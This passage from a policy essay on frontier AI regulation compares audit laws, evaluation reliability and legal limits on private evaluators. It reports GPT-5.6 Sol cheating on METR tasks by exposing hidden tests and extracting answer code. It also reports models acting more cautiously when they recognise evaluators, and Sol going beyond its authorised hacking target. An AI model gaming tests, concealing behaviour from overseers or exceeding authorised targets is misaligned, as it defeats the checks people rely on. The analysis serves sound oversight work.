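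The bill also lost a prohibition that might have mattered more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even without an audit clause, the state could have used an evaluator's finding about the nerve-agent filter to help prove a violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version follows California's transparency rules instead. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Illinois later adopted the same lower maximums.

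### Congress and the attempts to override the states

Federal bills differ most in who could stop a model. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over the information the department asked for, but the system would not have to pass the tests. A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and that daily minimum equals Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation. The department would report to Congress on what permanent rules should follow.

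A draft from Anthropic would let a court halt a model. The developer would get an independent hearing, which matters when the order could cost it billions of dollars. But courts are slow, and few judges could assess a disputed evaluation without their own experts. California's proposal lets officials act first, which suits cases where an AI agent is already attacking other companies' computers. A sensible statute could let officials order a short stop and require a court to approve anything longer.

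Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there, but the federal government has so far put more effort into stopping state laws than into replacing them. A draft of President Trump's 2025 spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation, Government Technology reported, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court.

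An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's strong opposition to such laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But Congress could override the states, and a single sentence in a federal statute could cancel the audit duty before the first report is due. The voluntary White House accord would not replace that duty.

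Illinois's emergency agency can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's, provided the federal law also requires independent audits and is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal law and then broke it would also violate the Illinois Act. This clause addresses the common complaint that companies will face fifty different audits, and other states could easily copy it.

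### The laws compared

| Law or proposal | Is an audit required? | Who sees the report? | Must the company answer or carry out recommendations? | Who can order a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The public and state officials, with redactions | No | Nobody under the Act; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The audited company | No | Nobody under these laws |
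| California's November 2026 proposals (not yet law) | Yes | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | State officials, who could order an emergency shutdown |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No audit report | No | Nobody through an audit; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly, for covered hiring tools | The public sees a summary | No | Nobody on the basis of a bad result; the city can fine for a missing audit |
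| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not yet law) | Yes, by the Department of Energy | The department | Must take part and supply information | Release is unlawful without taking part, but a bad result doesn't block it |

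## Whether an AI evaluation can support a binding decision

A regulator that orders an AI developer to fix something should expect to defend the order in court. The developer's lawyers will ask which rule the model broke, whether a second evaluator would get the same result, whether the first evaluator was competent and independent, and whether the regulator had the power to decide. Decades of practice have mostly settled these questions for audits of company accounts and inspections of ships' hulls, but not for AI evaluations, where the measurements are the weakest part.

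### Three results for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours a person would need, that a model completes half the time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR used software tasks, and the result helps it judge whether a model could automate AI research.

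Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it put hidden code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
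| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust, though there is a case for each treatment. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model can do honest engineering, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But breaking into the answer key also takes skill, which is a reason to count it as success, and a regulator may care about that skill more than any other. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two scores, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

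Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. The burden of proof would matter just as much. Sol would need the safeguards under all three methods if the developer had to show that the whole interval lay below 24 hours. If the regulator instead had to show that the whole interval lay above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt whether METR discarded the cheating or counted it as failure.

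METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a sensible expert judgment, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and a court might hesitate to rely on it when deciding whether to uphold an order.

### Two scores for another

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. Humans can solve every puzzle. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a best score for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

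The difference is the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzle. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize reports both because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's features.

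Astra's scores on the Standard harness also varied with the reasoning effort setting, from 17.5% to 62.7%, and were lower at low effort than with reasoning switched off. On the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%.

Readers soon lost track of these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

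OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A developer selling a model prefers the setup that produces the higher score. If a high score brought legal duties, the same developer would probably defend the Standard harness.

No sensible law would use ARC-AGI-3 as a limit, because it doesn't measure danger. But scores on tests of hacking or biology can vary with the setup in the same way. For those tests, a regulator should usually choose the strongest setup a skilled user could assemble, because an attacker wouldn't choose a weaker one.

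### What a legal threshold has to specify

A legal threshold therefore needs a fixed protocol. The protocol has to specify the model version, whether the safeguards are on, which harness and tools the model gets, how much compute it may use and how many attempts it may make. It also has to specify how to score cheating, who bears the uncertainty, and the exact wording of the prompts, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

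Developers can train their models to pass a fixed test, and the test may stop being useful as models improve. Astra scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure the longest time horizons. A legislature would do better to put the duty in the statute and let a regulator write the protocol, much as Congress left auditing standards to the PCAOB. The regulator could publish the method but keep the questions secret.

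### Models that notice who is asking

A fixed protocol gives repeatable results only if the model behaves the same way for everyone. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and the models adapted to the user. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. METR likewise found that Sol reasoned about the test environment.

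Effects this small would not overturn most findings, but they could move a model across a pass mark. They also make evidence of danger more reliable than evidence of safety. A model that gives usable instructions for a nerve agent during a test has shown that it can, whereas a model that refuses may have done so because it recognised the evaluator.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling can't reveal a problem before it happens. A regulator probably needs both samples of real use, to check whether test results hold up, and staged tests, to cover disasters that haven't happened yet.

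METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, it may be better behaved or better at hiding its misbehavior. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Findings that can carry legal weight now

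Findings about procedure avoid most of these problems. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the test it had promised, whether the right person approved the release, and whether the model on sale is the one the company tested. The auditor judges the developer against its own framework, and a second auditor can read the same records. A company might falsify those records, but courts already have ways to handle that.

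| Finding | Can another evaluator check it? | What it could support now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a promised test | Yes, from the records | A penalty, or an order to run the test |
| A filter let through help with a nerve agent in one attempt out of twenty | Yes, by repeating the attempts on the same version | An order to repair the filter, followed by a retest |
| The model has a time horizon of 71 hours | Only under the same protocol | More testing and temporary precautions |
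| The evaluator found no dangerous behaviour | Partly; a second test may have the same blind spots | Little by itself |

A failed filter can support a binding decision almost as well as a skipped test can. Although it is a finding about the model rather than the paperwork, the evaluator can show the regulator the failure itself. A capability score needs more interpretation. It can justify temporary precautions, which a regulator can lift if the score turns out to be wrong, but a permanent ban would need better evidence.

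A company can still pass such an audit by following a weak framework, a gap that California's proposed state standards would narrow.

### Four levels of assurance

A regulator also needs to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The paper's cost figures are very rough estimates, and its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed heavy investment soon after January 2026.

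| Level | Typical work | What it can miss | Expected readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of tests through the developer's interface, with some internal information | Deliberate concealment; abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out | Already possible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal documents and staff interviews; repeating some of the company's tests | Hidden training runs; problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
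| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

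Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of them work for organisations that carry out AI evaluations, so they have some interest in more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss. METR's test of Sol looks like AAL-1, since METR used the model through OpenAI's interface and relied partly on OpenAI's written answers. METR's staff are also spending months inside Anthropic, which looks closer to AAL-2.

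An audit's assurance level limits what an official can claim from it. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A regulator should not call this proof of safety. But if the same testing produced a working attack, the low assurance level would not be a reason to dismiss that finding.

Under the paper's proposal, each certificate would also name the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the model to users, and a material change to any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. Under a strict definition, a developer that updates its model every week would rarely hold a valid certificate.

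### Evaluators fit to give evidence

METR's report on Sol would be difficult to use as evidence for a binding decision, though not because of any fault in the testing. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, although METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. METR also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A statute could remove the difficulty by giving the evaluator the right to send its full results to the regulator, regardless of the contract's terms.

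Competent evaluators are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors beside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators would help, as it does in financial auditing, but there are too few of them to do so.

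Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, and that audit firms avoid depending on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%. An AI evaluator with six equal clients would get almost 17% of its fees from each, so they accept that the cap may have to be higher. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

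### Why an American agency has to adopt the finding

Congress can't simply give a private evaluator the power to issue orders, even if the evaluator is excellent. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers too. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Court objected partly because the companies making the rules could have interests opposed to their competitors'. A law that let OpenAI and Anthropic write a compulsory safety test for smaller developers would invite the same objection.

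Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the court upheld an amended law that let private boards of producers propose minimum prices. The boards could have this role because a federal commission could approve, reject or change their proposals.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned a different limit, the President's control over officials. Sarbanes-Oxley calls the PCAOB a private nonprofit corporation, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the court assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. It held, by five votes to four, that this double protection left the President with too little control. The court cancelled the board members' protection and let the PCAOB continue. A federal auditor of AI auditors modelled on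 the PCAOB would need leaders who could be dismissed by an official sufficiently accountable to the President.

The main recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise services, and a private company calculates the projections used to set the charge. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the FCC made every decision and used the company only for what SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* calls "non-binding advice". The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's work. The court replied that the scheme was lawful because nothing took effect without the agency's approval, however freely the agency gave it.

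On that reasoning, an agency could approve every recommendation an AI evaluator made. Doing so would be unwise, because courts can also strike down agency decisions for lacking a reasoned basis, and an agency that didn't understand the evaluation would struggle to provide one.

Lower courts disagree about whether a private body may impose penalties that a government agency reviews only afterwards. A federal law lets a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, investigate racehorse doping, impose fines and seek court orders without first asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can reverse a penalty, but by then it has usually taken effect. In June, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, again held that this arrangement is unconstitutional. According to Daily Racing Form, the court emphasised that the Authority could do all this without the FTC's agreement.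 The Sixth Circuit upheld the law, at least against a challenge to the whole of it, because the FTC can review each sanction and could write rules requiring the Authority to ask first. By 8 September, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in, the Congressional Research Service noted.

Legislators drafting an AI law needn't wait for the answer, because a law that lets no order or penalty take effect until an agency approves it should satisfy both courts. State laws must comply with the constitutional guarantee of due process and with limits in the state's own constitution, so the same design is prudent in Illinois or California.

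### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

European law reached a similar position in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion to make policy.

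The court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014, when it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to restrict short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in emergencies. The legislation set detailed conditions for using the power. But that regulator is a public agency, so the ruling gives only limited support for empowering a private evaluator.

Counting how often a filter fails on a prescribed set of questions would fit within *Meroni*, but deciding whether a model's overall risk is acceptable probably would not. Under the AI Act, outside experts can evaluate a model for the Commission, but only the Commission can demand a change. Notified bodies have more power over products, though they apply requirements set in legislation, and a national authority supervises them.

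### What the developer can demand in return

American due process generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes someone's property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), any further requirements depend on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and the public interest. In an emergency, officials can act first if they hold a prompt hearing afterwards. European law similarly guarantees the right to be heard, to see the file, to receive reasons and to go to court.

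These rights are harder to arrange for an AI evaluation than for a hull inspection. To contest a finding, a developer needs the protocol, the transcripts and the scoring. But if the developer sees every question, it can train its next model to pass. A regulator could show the developer only the failed attempts, then replace the questions they reveal. A second evaluator could then repeat the disputed part of the test.

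A regulator may have to seek fines in court rather than impose them itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury, which the SEC's own tribunal could not provide. AI developers might challenge some fines on the same ground. An order to repair a system, or to keep part of it switched off until it is repaired, would probably be harder to challenge this way.

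### Turning vague advice into an enforceable condition

Suppose an evaluator advises a developer to "improve monitoring of agents with internet access". No regulator could enforce that, because any change might count as an improvement. The table shows this advice rewritten as an order from a hypothetical regulator, with invented figures.

| Part | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every AI agent that can reach the internet by any route, including during training and testing |
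| Criterion | A monitor that the agent can't alter must block at least 95% of attempts to reach a computer outside an approved list |
| Test | An evaluator chosen by the regulator makes 300 varied attempts without notice; the monitor passes if it misses no more than 8 |
| Deadline | 45 days. Until the monitor passes, a person must approve every connection to a new site |
| Consequence | From day 46, agents have no internet access until the monitor passes |
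| Closure | The regulator confirms the pass in writing. The confirmation lapses after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the monitor or gives the agents a new model or new tools |
| Appeal | 10 working days to answer a draft of the order, with a retest of any disputed result by a second evaluator; afterwards, an appeal to a court |

The limit is set at eight misses so that an inadequate monitor is unlikely to pass by luck. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 15 of the 300 attempts on average and have only about a 3% chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. The developer therefore has to build a monitor that is better than the legal minimum to be fairly sure of passing. These odds hold only if the attempts are independent, because 300 copies of one trick would amount to little more than a single test.

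Under the order, the evaluator tests the monitor rather than the agent's behaviour. OpenAI has reported that, in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and an agent may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Scripting the forbidden connections lets an evaluator test the monitor without waiting for the agent to misbehave.

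Suppose the monitor misses 21 attempts. The regulator sends the developer a draft order, and the developer objects that ten of the misses involved a tool its agents don't have. The regulator accepts this, and a second evaluator runs 300 new attempts using only tools the agents have. The monitor misses 12, so the regulator issues the order. The developer may buy a new monitor, build one, or take its agents offline. It decides to build one. On day 38, the new monitor misses five attempts, and the regulator closes the finding.

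The order does not stop an agent from doing damage on an approved site. The regulator would need a separate rule on who may add sites to the list.

### Whether binding force would come too early

Critics of binding evaluations can point to the measurements above. If a legislature had made METR's tasks the legal test at the start of 2026, it would have had three different results for the same model by June. Developers would have optimized for that test, and evaluators would have had less reason to develop a better one.

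Making findings binding could also make evaluators timid. An evaluator whose finding can halt a product has to expect a lawsuit, and may report only what it can prove. A cautious auditor might leave out useful judgments such as METR's opinion that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Some auditors under the Digital Services Act already decline to reach conclusions on disputed duties. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. This would make auditors less afraid of lawsuits, but it wouldn't address their fear of losing a client.

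If evaluations stay advisory, however, the developer judges its own case, even when its revenue depends on the answer.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends a middle course. It argues that governments may entrench bad policy if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 relies on developers to design and disclose their own precautions and on public bodies to check their claims. The resulting evidence can then guide stricter laws. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California still has to strengthen its evaluators. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

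SB 53 is still weak on verification because it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. ARI, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI quotes the California policy report that first outlined "trust but verify", which says that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cites the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public.

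ARI is right about the gap, and a legislature could start to fill it without settling how to measure a time horizon. It could now require procedural audits and orders to repair demonstrated failures, and use capability scores only to trigger more testing or temporary precautions. The protocols behind those scores should have expiry dates. The scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on the Standard harness within a few months, so a year is probably long enough for a protocol to remain valid.
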